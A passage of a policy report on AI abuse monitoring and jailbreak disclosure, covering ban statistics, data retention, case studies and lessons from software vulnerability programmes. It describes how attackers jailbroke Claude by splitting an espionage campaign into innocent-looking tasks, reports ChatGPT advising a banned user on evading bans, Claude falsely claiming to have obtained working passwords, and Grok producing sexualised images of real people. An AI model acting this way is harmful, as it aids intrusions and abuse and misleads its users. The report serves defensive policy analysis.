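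Anthropic has a separate team for the most serious cases. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, so even abuse monitoring depends partly on information from outside the company. The investigators work out what the user did and, where the evidence allows, who they are.

The published accuracy figures cover only the first of these layers. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 missed about a fifth of the hard cyber cases in its tests, and account-level review is supposed to catch some of what they miss. The overall miss rate would be about 10% if that review caught half of the missed cases, but about 18% if it caught a tenth. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of missed cases account-level review catches, or what share of innocent accounts it flags.

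### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it can't connect those tasks.

Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rules to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and to the Mythos versions.

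Stored conversations also make a jailbreak report more useful. A developer that learns of a new technique can search the past month's conversations for other people using it, to find out whether one researcher has discovered it or an attack is in progress. The search could miss anyone who stopped using the technique before then.

Abuse monitoring mostly reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the June rule overrode the zero-retention agreements some businesses had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Many regulated companies have strict rules on who may see legal documents or financial information, so they found the models difficult to use on those terms.

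Governments can also demand data a company has kept. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information, and 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for ways to monitor for misuse without holding customers' data. In August OpenAI began testing a system that identifies misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its alternative about two weeks later, after pushback from business customers, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's scheme lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys.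 Anthropic's software scans the logs, but the customer's staff review whatever it flags.

This works well when a criminal has stolen a customer's login, because the customer is the victim and will want to stop the misuse. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, though that is less likely at a large bank than among anonymous users. Anthropic doesn't say whether customers must tell it about new jailbreaks that its software flags. If they don't have to, a jailbreak caught at one company could keep working everywhere else.

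Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal applications with no data retention. Anthropic still applies its classifiers and enforcement systems to this traffic, but by its own argument, misuse spread over many sessions will be harder to detect. It has accepted that risk for a limited time and can withdraw the arrangement if customers misuse it.

### Eleven million banned accounts

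Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
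| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't break these totals down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many bans involved jailbreaks. In August 2025 Anthropic gave only usage policy violations as grounds for bans, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries can use Claude. One person may hold many accounts, so 11.4 million bans could represent far fewer people.

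The rise in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, although its reviewers may have become more lenient. The number of wrongful bans is probably well above the 42,000 that were overturned, because most banned users never appealed. Applying the 10.6% rate to all bans would give about 1.2 million, which is probably too high because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

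Better detection can raise the number of reports even if users behave no worse. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic looked for child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with known images, and reported 613 items to the US clearinghouse for such material. By the second half it was also using classifiers, and it reported 5,005. In the first half of 2026, a classifier for previously unknown material accounted for 2,018 of its 15,079 reports. Anthropic would have missed most of those with its original method, so part of the increase came from better detection.

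### What the threat reports add

Both companies also publish case studies of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud and hacking to biological misuse. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical.

Some of the attackers moved fast. Anthropic linked several of them to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attacker also used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. A monitor that needs days to recognize such attackers can end their campaign, but not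 in time to protect the first victims.

One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. He also appeared to search bounty submissions for information about his targets. These bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but reports of working jailbreaks would be at least as attractive to attackers, so developers need to protect the reports they receive.

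Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers, and attackers who evaded both the classifiers and the monitors would not appear in it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a more systematic study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies what each user asked for and scores the risk from 0 to 100. About 69% of the users had sought help building tools such as malware. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and these users tended to have the highest risk scores.

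The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are doing riskier things with AI, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also included only 832 accounts, all chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025 alone, so these accounts are a small and unusually well-documented group.

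### The espionage campaign of 2025

One case is the best-documented example of both success and failure in abuse monitoring. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them.

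The attackers had jailbroken Claude by disguising their purpose and dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

The safeguards that judged individual requests didn't stop the attack. Its sustained activity, the kind of signal account-level monitoring looks for, eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities.

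By then, the attackers had already stolen data. In one example, Claude took between two and six hours to log into a victim's database with stolen credentials, create a hidden account for later access, and download and sort the contents. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams. If so, banning the attackers' Claude accounts would not have ended access to the victims' networks.

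Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. Anthropic also cut off some accounts before the ten days were over, so that period doesn't measure how long the attackers kept working. But an attacker who can empty a database in an afternoon can do a lot in just one of those days. Reading outside reports faster would probably not have helped, since Anthropic says it detected the activity itself and mentions no report about the jailbreak.

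Claude's errors limited the damage somewhat. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards and began developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks. Guru and colleagues later found that such an attack is hard to recognize from a list of its techniques. The group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 in their sample, but several low-risk users exceeded 30. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision.

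### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

Monitoring caught that account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected it and that human reviewers then decided it broke the rules on violence but showed no credible and imminent planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

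OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it avoided reporting too many people because unannounced police visits can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

These concerns are serious because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose 500 of a service's 500 million users are planning one. A review process that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else would send the police 450 real cases and about 50,000 mistaken ones. But OpenAI's reviewers had already examined this account and found it alarming enough to ban, so they were choosing from a much smaller group of accounts.

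OpenAI has since changed its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police.

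Detection failed later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the account only after the police had released her name. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026), which covers an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

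Much of this still relies on OpenAI's own account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that one lawsuit alleges the company's systems had flagged "gun violence activity and planning". British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and the conversations, and in September ordered it to produce documents. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review that order.

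Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open about how they handle such cases, rather than report more users to the police. Published referral criteria and counts would let outsiders judge a company's threshold for referring users. They could have saved lives in Tumbler Ridge only if they had led OpenAI to change its threshold.

### Grok's sexualised images

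Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes, and it often did, with no jailbreak needed. Many of the requests and images were public posts, so people could discover the problem without a monitoring system.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's maker limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January and tightened the rules again the following week, under pressure from the public and from regulators in several countries.

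The estimate stops just before the first restriction, so it doesn't cover the images produced afterwards. Reuters reporters who tested Grok some weeks later still obtained sexualised images with most of their prompts. The restrictions probably reduced the number of images, since far fewer people could request them on X, but these figures can't show by how much.

A channel for jailbreak reports would have helped little, because users were not getting around a safeguard. The company needed to decide that its product should refuse these requests, and it did so only after a public scandal.

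### Misuse that no monitor sees

Developers can monitor only the models they run themselves. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer sees no requests and can't ban the user or install a new classifier. A user banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can switch to such a model, though it may be less capable.

Attackers can also divide their work among companies. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. One company might see a request to translate a message and another a request to organize a list of names, neither of which suggests a crime. Developers can share information about particular attackers, but only after one developer has become suspicious. Stolen keys cause a similar problem, because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate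 customer.

People also trade jailbreaks on platforms that abuse monitoring of AI systems does not cover. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study of this trade by Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats on social media. People find jailbreaks on the forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and advertise them on X. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, says that jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now has its own "division of labor".

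Investigators can join some of these groups, but they struggle to tell criminals from hobbyists because breaking an AI company's rules can be legal. Sellers have little reason to use an official reporting channel, since a jailbreak loses its value once the developer fixes it and Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. The round-the-clock team that reads Anthropic's submissions will therefore rarely hear from sellers, though it might hear from a buyer or a researcher who has joined the group.

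### Why ban counts can't show a fall in harm

The number of abusive accounts that a developer catches depends on two things:

accounts caught = all abusive accounts × share caught

Developers publish only the left-hand side. The table uses invented numbers to show why that isn't enough, and assumes that every ban is correct.

| Case | Abusive accounts | Share caught | Bans | Abusive accounts missed |
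|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Second year, less misuse and better detection | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Second year, more misuse and the same detection | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 18,000 |

In both versions of the second year, the developer would announce that bans had doubled, although the number of abusive accounts it missed fell by two thirds in one version and doubled in the other. A fall in bans would be just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and banned 37% fewer in the first half of 2025, which could mean less misuse, weaker detection or fewer mass sign-ups.

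Even a correct total would count every abusive account equally, whether it was behind the espionage campaign or sent spam.

A developer could estimate the share of abusive accounts it catches by having testers misuse the live service without warning the monitoring staff. If the monitors caught 300 of 1,000 test accounts, the share would be 30%, and 3,000 correct bans would suggest about 10,000 abusive accounts in total. That total would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers.

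Outside reports can also help estimate how much abuse the monitors miss. Suppose monitors find 200 abusive accounts in a month and outsiders independently identify 50, 10 of which the monitors had already found. If the monitors caught the same share of all abusive accounts as they did of the outsiders' list, one fifth, the total would be about 1,000. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in much the same way. The method underestimates the total if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous offenders.

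Most people who report a jailbreak describe a technique and don't know who else is using it. But a developer could search its stored conversations for each reported technique and publish how often attackers had used it and how many of those uses its monitors had already flagged. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish these figures, although Anthropic stores 30 days of conversations and so already has much of the data it would need.

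## The record of software vulnerability disclosure

Software companies have handled vulnerability reports from outsiders for decades, so researchers have had time to study whether the reports lead to fixes. Most of these studies count reports and patches rather than attacks, so even in software, the claim that outside reporting reduces harm depends partly on inference.

### How CERT/CC handles a report

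A researcher who finds a software flaw can contact the vendor (the company that makes the software) or ask CERT/CC to coordinate. CERT/CC normally handles a case in six steps:

1. The researcher submits a report through a form.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It sometimes declines a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, or all the affected vendors if the flaw is in several products.
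4. An embargo begins, typically ending 45 days after CERT/CC first tries to reach the vendor.
5. The vendor develops and tests a patch. Where possible, companies that build on its product get the patch privately before the public does.
6. CERT/CC publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit for publicizing all new security vulnerabilities (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). The limit applies whether or not a patch exists. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, then publishes even if the vendor still hasn't responded.

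CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force vendors to act. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, a deadline it considers difficult enough for a large organization, and it doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

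A vendor that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment can have its statement published with the advisory. The researcher is free to publish at any time, unlike participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties.

### What CVSS leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much this would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system.

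A flaw can have a high CVSS score without anyone exploiting it. Resilient Cyber, whose author has criticized CVSS for years, cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help organizations cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

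The draft severity scales for jailbreaks could have the same problem. They rate how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, but don't base the score on records of actual use. A jailbreak version of EPSS would need those records, and developers hold most of them for the leading closed models.

### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws disclosed only to them. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites this study and a related one as evidence that vendors patch faster when a flaw is public, when they have more competition and when they are larger.

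The raw data seem to show the opposite, but a fair comparison has to adjust for severity. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003, shows that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suggests that people tended to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

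The blogger tried to do this with a statistical model and concluded that patches took about 35% longer when disclosure was private. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. However, the blogger appears to have reversed the direction of the effect. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that a patch arrives sooner, and the average effect of private disclosure was positive.

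The published coefficients fit the idea that publicity speeds up fixes only for 2003. For a flaw of average severity, a vendor in 2001 was about 2.8 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment if the flaw was private as if it was public. The ratio fell to 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. The blogger also calls the model's overall quality very poor.

This reanalysis is too weak to overturn the original study, but it is a reason not to apply the study's result to AI developers with much confidence. The data are also more than 20 years old. It is still plausible that a deadline helps, since a vendor that knows publication is coming has a reason to finish the patch first.

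### What higher rewards changed at Google

The evidence on bug bounties is better. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled its rewards for the most serious flaws in one of its main programmes, where they had hardly changed since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 confirmed flaws reported by 487 researchers.

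Google received reports of about 13 more flaws a month after the change, an increase of roughly 37%. Wang and colleagues could not firmly attribute this increase in the total to the higher rewards. The growth in high-value flaws was clearer. Experienced participants turned to more valuable targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined, although the total number of newcomers did not rise.

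Most of the researchers worked at Google, but they had unusually good data and reported the uncertain result as well as the favourable one. Their findings suggest that OpenAI's decision to double its reward for universal biology jailbreaks could attract a few more very skilled people. The findings are less informative about Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme, because introducing a reward may not have the same effect as raising an existing one.

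Bounties may also change how carefully a company tests its product before release. Gal-Or and colleagues built a mathematical model of a vendor, ethical hackers and malicious hackers. In the model, higher rewards make ethical hackers more likely to find severe flaws first, but vendors with a bounty release software earlier and with more flaws because they expect outsiders to find some of them later.

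This result is theoretical, and Gal-Or and colleagues say it isn't clear whether bounties improve software quality. A reporting channel could likewise tempt an AI developer to release a model before its safeguards are ready, because it makes early release easier to justify. Early release is riskier when a jailbreak could give someone a weapon on the first day.

Outside researchers who report bugs for bounties may replace some of the testing that a company's own staff would have done anyway. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a study of the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software. The study found that in-house contributors reported fewer bugs and did less other work after the programme began.

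### More channels and more weak reports

Outside reporting has become more common. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness* (Walshe and Simpson, 2022) cites a regular survey of companies' security practices, in which the share of companies running a bug bounty rose from 4% in 2014 to 15.6% in 2021. The paper attributes the wider growth of disclosure programmes partly to professional standards and government directives. One such directive, BOD 20-01, required US federal civilian agencies to accept reports from the public.

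BOD 20-01 goes further than the American AI laws, which require a contact address but not a channel for reporting flaws. A similar rule for AI developers would close the most basic gap in their policies. But the number of organizations with a channel doesn't measure how many flaws they fix, so that number isn't evidence that the directive improved security.

Walshe and Simpson also surveyed people who run disclosure programmes, receiving 39 responses and conducting eight interviews. They found that large numbers of low-quality reports were still taking up staff time, much as an earlier study had found in interviews from 2015 and 2016. The sample is small, but Google's experience is similar, in that most reports to its programmes don't lead to a confirmed flaw.

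AI makes this worse by letting people write a convincing report without finding anything. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 100, of which 10 are real. If AI tools multiply the 90 weak reports by ten, the team will receive 910 reports a week. It will find about one of the 10 real flaws if it checks 100 reports at random. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI bug-finding tools became popular in 2025, so their results may not describe the current market.

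Jailbreak reports could be easier to screen than software vulnerability reports, because a developer can require the exact prompts, run them automatically many times and have a classifier check the answers. The developer should not reject a report on the classifier's result alone, though, because FAR.AI's automated graders missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks.

Reading reports has other benefits. Organizations told Walshe and Simpson that they had used the information to change their testing, communication and security requirements. An AI developer could use a jailbreak report to improve the tests for its next model, even if the reported technique is too narrow to need an urgent fix.

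### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff reproduce it? | Usually, on the same version and settings | Often only some of the time | Detailed reports, with a success rate added |
| Does a patch close it? | Often, once users install it | The reported technique, but perhaps not its variants | Quick fixes, followed by repeated testing |
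| Does it affect several vendors? | Yes, if they share code or a standard | Sometimes, even if they built their models separately | Notice to every affected company |
| Is publication dangerous? | Mostly until users have patched | Prompts may help with variants, and harmful answers may stay dangerous | A deadline for publishing a summary |
| Who can judge severity? | Security specialists outside the vendor | Specialists in the harm, with suitable comparison tools | Independent scoring, at greater cost |

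Software patches and jailbreak fixes differ partly in degree. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that testing can't prove that commercial software has no flaws either. Both fields have to manage flaws that will always exist. But a software patch is more likely than a jailbreak fix to close a particular flaw for good, so an AI developer that counts fixed jailbreaks the way software vendors count patched flaws will probably overstate its progress.

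Advisories also serve a different purpose for jailbreaks than for ordinary software, where users need them to learn that they should install a patch. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT have nothing to install, so an advisory about a fixed jailbreak mainly helps businesses that are choosing a model and anyone who wants to check how quickly the developer acted, and neither group needs to see the prompts.

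A public summary would therefore be enough, as in the compromise on secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline could apply to the summary, which would keep some pressure on the developer. An embargo helps much less with open-weight models because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

The practice of notifying several companies about a flaw applies especially well to jailbreaks. CERT/CC often informs even vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw, if it trusts them and they can help find a solution. A jailbreak that works on Claude might also work on Gemini, and Google can test this only if someone tells it about the jailbreak. But software vendors that share a faulty component can often use the same patch, while each AI developer probably has to train its own fix.

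NIST has long scored the severity of software flaws itself instead of relying on vendors, which is also a useful precedent. Scoring jailbreaks independently would be harder, because an expert in cybersecurity may not be able to judge instructions for a biological weapon, and an expert who can judge them needs a secure way to read them.

### FLARE-AI and its link to CERT/CC

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, to connect AI researchers to this existing system. It has only six required fields and shows further questions where they apply. Reporters can send the same report to AI developers, CERT/CC, other security agencies and public databases. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, and reporters can download their reports and contact people themselves.

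FLARE-AI makes it easier to notify several companies, and its standard format should help recipients sort reports by computer. But it only delivers reports, so a company that ignores its own inbox can ignore these too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a concrete first step but note that it depends on developers choosing to engage. CERT/CC can add pressure only if it takes the case.

Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers might try to steal reports of unfixed flaws, and that people might abuse the tool's ability to contact many organizations at once. Not storing reports centrally limits the risk of theft, but every recipient still has to protect its own copy. Large companies may also find it easier than small ones to connect the tool to their systems. The tool doesn't currently format reports for regulators, so sending one may not satisfy a legal duty.

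CERT/CC's default deadline is another difficulty. A reporter who asks for CERT/CC's help agrees to let it make the final decision on its own coordination and publication. Its policy allows it to delay or withhold an advisory, which it would probably have to do with a working weapons jailbreak. CERT/CC and the developers would do better to agree on rules for such cases in advance than to negotiate them during an emergency.

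### An independent clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities, and would also take on some tasks that CERT/CC leaves to others. It would check submitters' identities, host shared data for training classifiers and pay rewards from a fund supported by the participating developers. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each fix took.

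Those statistics would be among the proposal's main benefits. After several years, researchers could use them to test whether deadlines or rewards lead developers to fix jailbreaks faster, instead of relying on evidence about software patches from 2001.

The organization would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, because it would hold unfixed jailbreaks for many of the most capable models. Checking identities would keep some of them out but discourage people who want to report anonymously. The shared training data would also need careful checking, since researchers have shown that tampered reports can corrupt a classifier.

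Funding could also affect a clearinghouse's independence. If a few developers paid most of its costs, it would have a reason to avoid giving them high severity ratings or publishing reports that embarrass them. CERT/CC had US Defense Department funding when it introduced its 45-day rule, so it didn't depend on the vendors it was pressuring. A clearinghouse could reduce the problem by paying its staff with government or charitable funding and using developer money only for rewards.

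Developers would also have to accept its deadlines. Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work suggests that at least one large company would resist them. But a developer could meet a deadline for publishing a summary without having solved the whole problem. It could say that it had blocked the reported technique and was still working on variants.

### Government intake of jailbreak reports

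CNAS would give the central role to the US government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive and test jailbreaks, and meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The agencies would share findings across the government and authorize public disclosure in a way that minimizes the security risk.

Government specialists could examine weapons-related answers that few private organizations could handle safely. A standing process would also have helped in June 2026, but it would not guarantee a fair result. The NSA helped assess Amazon's finding then, too.

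*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government recipient of reports needs: information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. CAISI and the NSA probably meet the first two better than most agencies. Independence is more doubtful, because the NSA also conducts espionage and could sometimes benefit from a flaw that stays open.

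Control over publication would also differ from CERT/CC's practice. If researchers needed the agencies' permission to publish, the government could keep an embarrassing jailbreak secret indefinitely, just as a company can under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers outside the US might be especially reluctant to report on those terms. A fixed deadline for a public summary, with a written reason required for any extension, would reduce the risk of indefinite secrecy while still letting the agencies withhold dangerous details.

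### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum already has a private arrangement of this kind. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to model security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities.

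Eight months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said that details of how the agreement worked and how firms used it were unclear. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* partly answered this criticism by reporting that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this information had supported their efforts to improve safety.

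The progress report gives no number of jailbreaks shared, no time between discovery and notification, and no example of a model that became harder to jailbreak as a result. The Forum has good reasons to keep the techniques secret, but it could publish totals without revealing any of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to disclose how much members use the channel. Until it does, the report is evidence that members share jailbreaks, but not that sharing reduces harmful outputs.

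Another limit is that the Forum's original agreement covered only members, though the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, was not covered. Kolt and colleagues favour letting developers receive safety information only if they also contribute, since this gives them a reason to join. That rule is sensible for research on better safeguards, but if a dangerous jailbreak already works on an outsider's model, withholding the information would leave the public at risk because the company refused to take part. CERT/CC's practice of notifying affected vendors is safer in such a case.

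Companies may also hold back information for legal reasons. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Lawmakers could address this by making the duty depend on what happened, whether or not a company had told its competitors.

The agreement would probably not have prevented the June shutdown. Amazon and Anthropic were both members, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its finding. The agreement helps companies exchange jailbreaks, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide how serious a jailbreak is when a developer and the government disagree.
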